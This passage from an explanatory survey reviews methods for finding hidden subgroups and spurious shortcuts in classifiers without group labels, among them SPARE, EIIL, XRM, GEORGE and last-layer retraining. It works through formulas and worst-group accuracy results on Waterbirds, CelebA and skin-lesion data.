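*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPARE, which also uses an early model but doesn't rely on its mistakes. After one or two epochs, SPARE clusters the examples within each class by the network's outputs. It then retrains, sampling examples from small clusters more often. An early model might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for a pelican on a lake and 0.6 for a pelican in a forest. Both predictions are correct, so neither image would enter an error set, but clustering can still separate them.

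Yang and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose output at first grows almost linearly with the number of training steps. Let $\lVert v_c \rVert$ and $\lVert v_s \rVert$ be the strengths of the real feature of class $c$ and of the shortcut. Their contributions to the output grow in proportion to

$$\text{real feature: } \lVert v_c \rVert^2 \, \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \lVert v_s \rVert^2 \, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n},$$

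where $n_c$ is the size of the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with the shortcut in this class and in the other one. For waterbirds, the training counts give 1,057 − 184 = 873 for the shortcut and 1,113 for the real feature. If bird and background were equally strong features, water would therefore contribute 78% as much as the bird.

In this analysis, every example of a class has the same real feature, so only the background and some noise can separate examples within the class. Real birds differ in how easy they are to recognise, and a cluster could reflect that rather than the background. Yang and colleagues also expect a clear separation only when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the label and stronger than the real feature.

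On CelebA, the groups that JTT inferred mostly matched hair colour, which is the label itself. This fits the large number of blond women in JTT's error set. SPARE's groups mostly matched gender, the actual shortcut.

The difference matters more when a dataset has two shortcuts. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) usually match the label. When both were misleading, accuracy fell by 40 to 52 points under JTT, depending on the stopping epoch, and by 8.9 points under SPARE. Yang and colleagues attribute this to JTT finding too few of the minority examples. JTT then has to weight those few heavily, which can strengthen any other shortcut they share.

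The researchers also tested SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in nine broad classes with no known shortcut. SPARE's clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs on leaves. The researchers then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 82.6% for JTT. This comparison somewhat favours SPARE, since they labelled the shortcut that SPARE had found. Accuracy on minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, but these percentages fit a test group of just 26 images, which would mean only three more frogs were classified correctly.

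SPARE still has to stop at the right epoch. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch by comparing the clusters with group labels on validation data, although they had to search only the first two epochs. On Restricted ImageNet, they inspected the clusters from four different epochs instead.

### Searching for the split that breaks the model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, treat the missing groups as something to solve for. Their method, EIIL, starts from a trained reference model and looks for a division of the data into two parts, called environments, in which the model's outputs mean different things. A model is invariant if examples with the same internal representation are equally likely to have a given label in both environments:

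$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

A model that looks only at the background represents all birds on water alike. If one environment contains the birds whose background matches their type and the other contains the rest, the division violates the condition as much as any division can, because every bird on water is a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second.

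To search for such a division, EIIL gives each example a probability $q_i$ of belonging to an environment and adjusts these probabilities to maximise

$$\left\lVert \nabla_w \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i \, \ell(w \cdot f(x_i), y_i) \right\rVert_{w=1}.$$

The number $w$ multiplies all of the model's scores, so the gradient measures how much the loss in that environment would change if the model became more or less confident. Suppose the model gives a score of 3 for "waterbird" to two birds on water, one a waterbird and the other a landbird. The derivative of the logarithmic loss is −0.14 for the waterbird and 2.86 for the landbird. Grouping confident mistakes in one environment therefore makes its gradient large. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation, which put the reference model's errors in one environment and its correct predictions in the other.

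Putting all the waterbirds in one environment and all the landbirds in the other also maximizes the violation of the invariance condition, but this division reveals nothing about the background.

EIIL then trains a second model on the inferred environments, for example with group DRO. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL worked better when the reference model wasn't fully trained, so users still have to choose when to stop training it.

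### Mistakes on held-out halves

A network can't memorise an example it never trains on. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) use this fact to avoid early stopping. XRM (cross-risk minimisation) trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data, and checks each one on the other's half.

Held-out mistakes alone would not be enough, because an ordinary network classifies more than half of even the worst group correctly. XRM therefore makes the networks worse on purpose. When the network that didn't train on an example predicts a class with probability $p$, XRM changes the example's training label to that class with probability

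$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, this is $2p - 1$. If one network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird in a forest, the other network will probably train on that picture as a landbird (the chance is 90% at each step). This strengthens its association between forests and landbirds, which leads to more confident mistakes and more changed labels. If the first network had been unsure, with a probability of 0.55, the chance would be only 10%.

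Finally, XRM flags every example that either network misclassifies. It can also do this for validation data, and it selects settings by keeping the pair of networks with the most changed labels. No step needs group labels. But a mislabelled or unusually difficult picture can also produce a confident held-out mistake, and XRM cannot distinguish such pictures from exceptions to the shortcut.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with three kinds of groups in the same set-up, averaging ten runs. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

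| Dataset | Class labels only | Human-labelled groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |

XRM's groups did about as well as the human-labeled ones, but this depends partly on group DRO. When the researchers instead discarded data until all groups were the same size, XRM's groups gave 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% for the human-labeled groups.

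### Sensitivity to blur after training

In August 2026, Kumar reported a signal that appears only after training has finished, when the loss is close to zero on every group. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. Kumar reasons that the network's predictions are more fragile for minority examples, which it has memorised one by one.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | Flagged |
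|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flags 462 images, 169 of them from the minority groups, for a recall of 70.4%, a precision of 36.6% and an enrichment of about 7. JTT's error set had a recall of roughly 49% and a precision of 46% for the same two groups, but it came from a different model and training procedure.

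Kumar then retrained the network, sampling equally from flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the same procedure with the true groups reached 85.8%. The flag rates imply that the share of sampled waterbirds pictured on land rose from 5% to about 26%, and the share of sampled landbirds pictured on water rose from 5% to about 18%. This difference may be why accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but by only 3.2 points for landbirds on water.

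The evidence is limited because Kumar tested only one dataset, with one random seed and one blur strength, and didn't compare the method with others under matched conditions.

The result could also occur without memorisation, because the blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour. A network that recognises a gull in a forest by its bill could no longer detect the bill and rely on the forest instead. If so, the method should work only for coarse shortcuts. If the shortcut is a thin chest drain on an X-ray, blurring might remove it and change the predictions for the majority.

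### Newer signals, and the lack of fair comparisons

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) also uses training mistakes, but uses them to change the classifier's outputs. The network starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" one for the examples it got right and a "hard" one for those it got wrong, and training continues on these new labels. The finished network predicts both a class and a difficulty for a new image. On Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land ended up in the hard part of their own class, as did 73.3% of blond men on CelebA. The method needs no group labels to decide how often to split.

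A single difficulty score doesn't show whether an image is hard because of its background or because of the bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* therefore computes two scores, using two networks. The first network's training gives more weight to examples that already have a low loss, which keeps it relying on the shortcut. The second network trains with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its class scores, so learning the shortcut again does little to lower its loss. An image's two difficulty scores are its average losses over training, one from each network.

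The paper also compares scores by using each one to select 10% of the data and retraining in the same way. Keeping the examples with the largest early prediction errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on a variant of UrbanCars, where a random 10% gave 51.1%. The two-score method reached 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on the UrbanCars variant. However, it deliberately mixes exceptions with ordinary examples, so better scoring may not explain all of the gain.

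Most other comparisons treat the methods less equally. Pezeshki and colleagues ran their own method but took the results for rival methods from earlier papers. This can matter a lot, since EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 64.5% to 87.3% across the tables in these papers. The lowest figure comes from tuning without group labels. Garg and colleagues did run JTT, EIIL and their own method with the same tuning budget, on a digit dataset where one digit is rare. The three scored 92.2%, 94.0% and 93.7%, while the published figure for standard training is 93.9%. None of these papers tests SELF, SPARE, EIIL, XRM and blur sensitivity together.

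### What if the shortcut is not the easier feature?

Garg and colleagues give a formula for how much a method based on mistakes depends on the first model following the shortcut. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and suppose that the model departs from the shortcut on a fraction $\epsilon$ of every group. The minority's share of the mistakes is then

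$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, this is 72% for $\epsilon = 0.02$, but only 32% for $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is 5%, the same as in a random sample.

Creager and colleagues tested this dependence on coloured digits by varying how many labels were wrong. When many were wrong, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, so the reference model learned colour and EIIL worked. When few were wrong, the reference model learned shape, the correct feature. Standard training then did well, but EIIL failed because it searched for a division of the data that would make the final model ignore shape. When the researchers substituted a reference model programmed to use only colour, EIIL worked at every level of label noise, so its search was sound as long as the reference model relied on the wrong feature.

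Pezeshki and colleagues showed the problem more clearly by building pairs of datasets with indistinguishable training data. In each pair, shape still predicts the label in one test set, while colour does in the other. The percentages in the first column show how often each feature agrees with the label in training.

| Training data | Feature that holds at test time | Standard training | XRM with group DRO | Best possible |
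|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM helps when shape is the right feature and hurts when colour is, because a network learns colour faster in all four cases. The training data are the same within each pair, so analysing them cannot show which method to use. That choice requires outside knowledge of whether the feature the network learns first is the one it should ignore.

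## Can clustering a classifier's internal features recover the groups?

Most of the methods so far look for examples that a model gets wrong or that are hard for it to classify. Clustering instead groups examples that the model represents similarly, even if it classifies them all correctly. In the experiments below, clustering usually captures most of a hidden group but often mixes in many ordinary examples. The results depend heavily on which network supplies the features.

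Clustering can reveal the chest drains that average performance hid. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) point out in *Probing clustering in neural network representations* that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the features of a chest X-ray network and found a large cluster of collapsed lungs with drains.

### How GEORGE works

The best-known method of this kind is GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues first published in 2020. It has six steps:

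1. Train a classifier by standard training.
2. Run it on the training data and record each example's penultimate-layer features.
3. Reduce each list of features to one or two numbers.
4. Cluster the examples within each class, choosing the number of clusters automatically.
5. Split the clusters further, to catch small groups that step 4 missed.
6. Train a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

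Step 3 normally uses UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to reduce the number of dimensions while mostly keeping examples with similar features close together. Step 4 fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several bell-shaped clouds, and assigns each example to the cloud it most probably came from.

To choose the number of clouds, GEORGE tries every number from 2 to 10 in each class and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. For a single example, this score is

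$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An example with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75, while one halfway between two clusters scores about 0.

GEORGE includes step 5 because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the rare groups on which a model fails tend to form small clusters. The step splits each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a new cluster if it isn't tiny and its examples have a higher silhouette score than they had before the split.

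Simply using many clusters works less well. Sohoni and colleagues tested this on U-MNIST, where the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the training data contain only 5% of the usual number of 8s. Worst-group accuracy fell from 96.3% with five clusters per class to 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, GEORGE used neither UMAP nor the extra splitting. It reduced each example's features to one number, which measures how far the example lies from the classifier's decision boundary and on which side. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering this number essentially picks out the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE is therefore closer to JTT on these two benchmarks than it appears from the six steps.

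### What does a gap in accuracy imply?

A classifier's prediction depends only on the features. If two groups in a class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their feature distributions differ at least somewhat.

Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size, on which a model has training accuracies $x$ and $y$, with $x > y$. If we divide the class into correct and incorrect predictions, the first group's share of the correct ones and the second group's share of the incorrect ones are

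$$\frac{x}{x+y} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-y}{2-x-y}.$$

With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, these shares are 60% and 80%. Random guessing would give 50% for both.

But the groups may not form two clusters. A gap of 30 points guarantees only that their distributions differ by at least 30%, so up to 70% of each could overlap with the other. The class might be one continuous cloud with the decision boundary running through it.

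The result also looks much weaker when one group is rare. Suppose the group with 60% accuracy makes up 50 of 1,000 examples. The model gets 20 of those 50 wrong and 95 of the other 950, so the rare group accounts for only 17% of the mistakes. And if the network has memorised its training data, there is no gap in training accuracy between the groups.

A distinct cluster is also not necessarily a failure group, because a model might represent black cats and white cats very differently and still recognise both equally well.

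### The Gaussian-mixture theorem

Sohoni and colleagues prove a stronger result for data in which the groups do form clusters. One of their examples can be read as a simplified version of Waterbirds. Suppose each image has two features, the first measuring the background and the second measuring mostly the bird. Waterbirds lie close to (4, 4) on water and (−4, 2) on land, while landbirds lie close to (4, −2) on water and (−4, −4) on land.

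If the minority groups are very rare, standard training learns to add the two features and predict "waterbird" when the sum is positive. Waterbirds on water score 8, but waterbirds on land score −2, so the model misclassifies the ones on land. Group DRO learns to subtract the first feature from four times the second, which gives both kinds of waterbird a score of 12. Group DRO requires each example's group label, but here the groups form four tight clusters that a clustering method could easily find.

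The theorem concerns a version of GEORGE that gives each example a probability of belonging to each group. It first estimates the distribution of features in every group, and then estimates the loss on group $c$ of class $y$ as

$$\hat{R}_c = \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \frac{\hat{p}(x_i \mid c)}{\hat{p}(x_i \mid y)} \, \ell(f(x_i), y),$$

where $n_y$ is the size of the class. The fraction gives more weight to examples that are more typical of the group than of the class as a whole. Let $\hat{f}$ be the classifier that minimises the largest of these estimates, and let $R_{\text{worst}}$ be the true worst-group loss. Then, with high probability,

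$$R_{\text{worst}}(\hat{f}) - \min_f R_{\text{worst}}(f) \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, four times as much data halves the bound. Training with the true group labels gives the same rate.

The assumptions are demanding. Each group must have its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space we can observe, and the algorithm that estimates the mixture must be given the number of groups. The loss and the classifier must change gradually with their inputs, and the classifier's parameters must be bounded. Even then, the hidden constants depend on the data, and the bound gets worse as the rarest group gets smaller.

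The estimation result behind the theorem also requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of features. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, that square is about 4.2 million, while Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. Reducing the features to one or two numbers avoids this problem, but the groups must then be Gaussian after the reduction. In the experiments, Sohoni and colleagues assigned each example to a single cluster because this worked better than using cluster probabilities in early tests. The theorem therefore helps explain why GEORGE might work, but it doesn't guarantee the results below.

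### How well did the clusters match the groups?

For each group on which the standard model did poorly, Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that matched it best. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs, which the classifier sorts into benign and malignant. The last column shows how many training runs produced a cluster with at least the precision and recall listed.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
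|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST: the digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| ISIC: benign, no coloured patch | 48% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
| ISIC: benign, biopsied | 23% | 77% | 92% | 70% |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 100% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well clustering works in practice, because finding the best-matching cluster requires the true group labels. Someone without them would have to work out which cluster to look at.

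The Waterbirds percentages mean that GEORGE's cluster of about 270 waterbirds contained about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land. JTT's error set contained 49 of the 56, so the two methods found about the same number. They differed more on the 184 landbirds on water. JTT flagged only about 69 of these and hardly any ordinary landbirds, whereas GEORGE's cluster of about 520 landbirds contained about 171. GEORGE has to divide every class, including one that the model mostly classifies correctly, so it finds more of this group but also includes many more ordinary landbirds.

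A high recall can mean little when precision is low, as it is on CelebA. About 60 of every 1,000 blond faces are men. With a recall of 88%, the cluster contains 53 of them, but with a precision of 14%, it also contains about 324 women, about a third of all the blond women. Choosing the same number of blond faces (about 377) at random would give about 23 men.

### Which network should supply the features?

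Sohoni and colleagues got a much purer cluster when they replaced the hair-colour classifier's features with those of BiT (Big Transfer), a network trained on a very large collection of images. Precision rose to 93%, but recall fell to 68%. The two clusters compare as follows per 1,000 blond faces.

| Source of features | Faces in cluster | Men | Women | Men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair-colour classifier | 377 | 53 | 324 | 7 |
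| BiT | 44 | 41 | 3 | 19 |

The likely reason is that the first clustering used a single number, which mainly reflects how blond a face looks to the classifier. Blond men get low values, but so do many women. BiT's features contain much more information unrelated to hair. Among non-blond faces, the BiT clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy.

But BiT's features did worse than the classifier's own on the other three datasets. On the digits, for example, clustering BiT's features never put the 8s in a cluster of their own. GEORGE's automatic selection rule doesn't solve this problem. The BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores on every dataset, so the rule would have rejected BiT even on CelebA, where it worked best. Sohoni and colleagues suggest choosing between features with a small validation set that has group labels, but this requires already knowing the groups.

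The same difficulty arises in recent medical work. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares clusters based on CLIP, a network trained to match general images with captions, and BiomedCLIP, a counterpart trained on biomedical data. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP clusters were linked to lung disease, but none of the CLIP clusters were. However, BiomedCLIP missed differences in body mass index, possibly because the radiology reports in its training data mention it less often than age. The paper recommends combining several networks.

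Another option is to cluster features from a separate network, such as CLIP, together with the classifier's predicted probabilities. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) does this with a Gaussian mixture, adapting the slice-discovery method Domino. The separate network's features can capture artefacts unrelated to the diagnosis, while the predicted probabilities add information about the task. Unlike GEORGE, this version doesn't need class labels, so a hospital could use it on new images before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses.

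### Does training on the clusters help?

The next table shows worst-group accuracy when group DRO uses GEORGE's clusters or the true groups.

| Dataset | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |

On CelebA, GEORGE with BiT features reached 87.3%, almost as high as with the true groups. The gain from 40.3% to 53.7% with the classifier's own features is less impressive than it looks, because group DRO did better there even with randomly chosen groups.

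In a 2026 comparison by Garg and colleagues on a five-class set of coloured digits, standard training got every image in the worst group wrong, while GEORGE reached 76.4% accuracy on that group, JTT 74.5%, and group DRO with the true groups 78.5%. Clustering did almost as well as using the true groups when the shortcut was as conspicuous as colour. The comparison also lists worst-group accuracies of 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA for ExMap, a 2024 method that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. Both are well above the results for GEORGE with its default features. Heatmaps may separate the groups better because they show directly whether the network relied on the bird or the background.

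### Worst-cluster accuracy as an estimate

Clusters might also be useful for estimating a classifier's worst-group accuracy when nobody has labelled the groups. If the clusters match the groups, accuracy on the worst cluster should be close to accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset and model | Average | Worst cluster | True worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
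| Waterbirds, GEORGE | 95.7% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| U-MNIST, standard | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| U-MNIST, GEORGE | 97.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, standard | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA, GEORGE | 94.6% | 70.8% | 53.7% |

Accuracy on the worst cluster works well as a warning. Anyone who saw 56.7% on one CelebA cluster would know that the model does much worse on some examples than its 95.7% average suggests. But worst-cluster accuracy overestimates worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points for the standard Waterbirds model and by 16 to 17 points for both CelebA models, because an impure cluster mixes the worst group with examples that the model handles better.

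Estimates from the purer BiT clusters were slightly too low. They were 33.9% for the standard CelebA model (the true figure was 40.3%) and 83.3% for the model trained on BiT clusters (the true figure was 87.3%).

On U-MNIST the estimate is also too low, but here the reason is that GEORGE often found a small cluster of 7s written with a bar through the stem, on which accuracy was below 90%. The official groups are the ten digits, so the "true" worst-group accuracy does not reflect this failure.

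Sohoni and colleagues suggest that worst-cluster accuracy can also show how much retraining has helped. On CelebA it rose by 14.1 points, close to the 13.4-point rise in true worst-group accuracy. But on Waterbirds it rose by only 1.5 points, while true worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9.

### The coloured patches and the biopsied lesions

The skin-lesion data are the best evidence that clustering can find something a list of mistakes would miss. About half of the benign lesions were photographed with a brightly coloured patch, and all of these photographs come from one source collection. The patch is unrelated to the lesion, but it makes those images very easy to classify as benign.

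GEORGE put images with and without a patch into different clusters more than 99% of the time. In the recovery table, recall for images without a patch is only 59% because GEORGE often split them between two clusters. Merging those clusters raises recall above 97%, with precision above 99%.

In 70% of the runs, at least 77% of the images in one of these clusters showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Nobody had labelled this group for the experiment, but Sohoni and colleagues could identify it afterwards because the archive records how doctors confirmed each diagnosis.

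The standard model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign lesions included only those without a patch, and 0.875 when they included only those that had needed a biopsy. A clinic that relied on the overall figure would overestimate the model's performance on the lesions that doctors find hardest to judge.

An error set would have been of little use here because it would have contained no benign lesions. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, and standard models learned to classify all the benign ones correctly. The method of Garg and colleagues, which divides examples by whether the model classified them correctly during training, separated 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

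Finding the groups didn't make it possible to repair the model. GEORGE's AUC was 0.912 on images without a patch and 0.876 on biopsied lesions. Even group DRO with the true patch labels barely lowered the training loss on images without a patch, which suggests that these lesions are inherently difficult for the network. None of the nine methods Garg and colleagues list scores above 0.880 on the biopsied lesions.

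### When do groups form clusters?

Nguyen and Kornblith studied this question by hiding labels they already had. They combined categories of everyday photographs into broad classes, trained networks on only the broad labels, and then clustered the features within each class. The clusters matched the original categories only weakly when the classes were natural ones, whose members look alike, but much better when the researchers assigned categories to classes at random.

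They suggest that a network can recognise a natural class by features its members share, so it has little need to represent them differently. A random class has no such shared features, so the network has to learn each category within it separately. The skin lesions fit this explanation, because a network that recognises some benign lesions by a coloured patch needs other features to recognise the rest.

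The clusters also varied between training runs. When networks differed only in their random starting point, their clusters matched the true categories about equally well but often grouped the images quite differently. Sohoni and colleagues also saw some variation, with the 8s forming a good cluster in only 80% of runs and the biopsied lesions in only 70%. A cluster from a single run is therefore weak evidence, and it is worth checking whether it reappears after retraining.

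The type of network also matters. On the digits, Sohoni and colleagues found clear clusters in a small convolutional network but much less separation in a simple fully connected one. Nguyen and Kornblith found that a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches) gave worse clusters than a ResNet-50. The best layer to cluster varies too, and isn't always the penultimate one. Clusters in the ResNet-50 were best near the end of the network, but those in VGG-16, an older design, were best at the first of its three fully connected layers.

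Mislabelled examples can form a cluster that looks like a rare failure group. When Sohoni and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels, GEORGE still helped if it discarded small clusters and each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had members. They didn't try this on Waterbirds or CelebA, where even a low rate of mislabelling could produce more wrong labels than the smallest group has members.

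### Distance from the class centre

Later methods often replace general-purpose clustering with a simpler question: is an example closer to the centre of its own class or to that of another? In December 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, used this to divide each class in two. Let $C_y$ be the average feature vector of an example's own class and $C_{y'}$ that of the nearest other class. The method computes

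$$d(x) = \lVert x - C_y \rVert^2 - \lVert x - C_{y'} \rVert^2$$

and treats an example as part of the minority if $d(x)$ is positive.

To see why this can work, suppose that one feature is +2 for a water background and −2 for a land background, another is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird is at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird centre but only 4.0 from the landbird centre, so the method flags it.

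Li and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting the division is perfect if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1,$$

where $\rho$ is how often the shortcut agrees with the label and $B$ is the size of the shortcut feature relative to the real one. With $\rho = 0.95$, $B$ has to be larger than about 1.05. The condition has the same form as the one under which the loss on the minority rises early in training. Assigning examples to the nearest class centre is also a simple way of classifying them, so the flagged examples are really the error set of a nearest-centre classifier. The method avoids early stopping, but it still needs a strong shortcut, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work with weaker ones.

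To repair the classifier, they estimate where the centre of the class would be without the correlation by averaging each of the two parts separately and taking the midpoint of the averages. In the example, the midpoint of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), which keeps the bird and cancels the background. They then learn to rescale and shift each feature to move examples towards this midpoint, and train a new final layer on equal numbers of examples from the two parts. This takes seconds once the features are available.

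The table shows worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Standard training | Li and colleagues | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% |

The division matters. When Li and colleagues learned the rescaling on Waterbirds with random examples in place of the two parts, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%. The method also worked with a small vision transformer, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.1% to 89.1%, even though Nguyen and Kornblith got poorer clusters from such networks. However, Li and colleagues learned the rescaling with validation data, and half of the Waterbirds validation images come from minority groups, so some of the improvement on Waterbirds may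 come from this more balanced data.

### Updating the groups as the features change

GEORGE clusters the features of one network and then trains another, whose features may be different. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the groups should come from the network being repaired. After a short period of ordinary training, the method computes how much more each example resembles the average of its own class than that of the other class. It then splits the training data at the median of this score and continues training the same network, with a penalty for behaving differently on the two halves.

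Splitting at the median avoids having to guess the size of the minority, but it limits precision. If 5% of the examples contradict the shortcut, as in Waterbirds, they can make up at most 10% of the lower half. Wang and colleagues report a case in which such examples made up 68% of the lower half and 1% of the upper half. If the halves were equal in size, about 35% of all the examples contradicted the shortcut, a far larger share than in Waterbirds.

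They also tested whether it matters which network supplies the groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with groups from the network being trained and 69.0% with groups from a separate, fixed network. But the full method then retrains the final layer on validation data with true group labels, and after that step there was almost no difference between the two (90.3% and 90.6%).

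## Does better worst-group accuracy show that the right groups were found?

Papers on these methods usually report worst-group accuracy after retraining, but a large gain does not prove that the method found the hidden group. The last experiment with ProME is a reason for caution, because retraining the last layer with true group labels almost erased the difference between its two sets of groups. A gain can come from better groups, but also from balancing the class labels or from tuning the method with group labels.

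A method can also find the right groups without improving worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE separated skin lesions with and without a coloured patch almost perfectly, but retraining on those clusters didn't improve the classifier.

### Swapping and removing the flagged images

Liu and colleagues tested whether JTT's gain on Waterbirds depends on the particular images in its error set. They replaced each flagged image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The individual images hardly mattered as long as the set contained the same number from each group.

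This is a weak test for waterbirds on land, because the error set contains about 49 of the 56, and 49 chosen at random would include about 43 of the same images. It is a stronger test for waterbirds on water, because 136 of the 1,057 are flagged, and 136 chosen at random would include only about 17 of them.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues removed every waterbird on water from the error set. The shortcut gives the right answer for these images, so they are false alarms if the aim is to find the minority groups. Removing them raises the minority groups' share of the set from 46% to 97%, by the counts estimated earlier, but worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points, to 80.7%.

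The likely reason is the effect on the retraining data. The table shows the share of birds on each background that are waterbirds, assuming JTT still repeats each flagged image 100 times.

| Training data | Birds on water | Birds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 1.6% |
| With the full error set repeated | 67% | 56% |
| With waterbirds on water removed from the error set | 13% | 56% |

With the full error set, the background is nearly useless for predicting the label. After the removal, the background predicts the label again, but in the opposite direction, because most birds on water are now landbirds. Repeating the smaller, purer set about 30 times would have brought the two shares close together (33% and 29%), so that set might have worked well with a different number of repetitions.

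Either way, a set that matched the minority groups much better produced a worse model. The repair requires a mix of groups that breaks the link between background and label. The choice of individual examples can still matter elsewhere, as it did when LaBonte and colleagues finetuned on high-loss comments from CivilComments.

### How much does class balancing achieve?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, trains a whole network in the standard way, then retrains only the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The reasoning is that standard training teaches the network to recognise the bird, but the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

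DFR needs a group label for every held-out example it uses. LaBonte and colleagues tried the same procedure without group labels, sampling equally from each class instead of each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy, and its first row is a standard model trained on both the training data and the held-out data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
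| Standard training, balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

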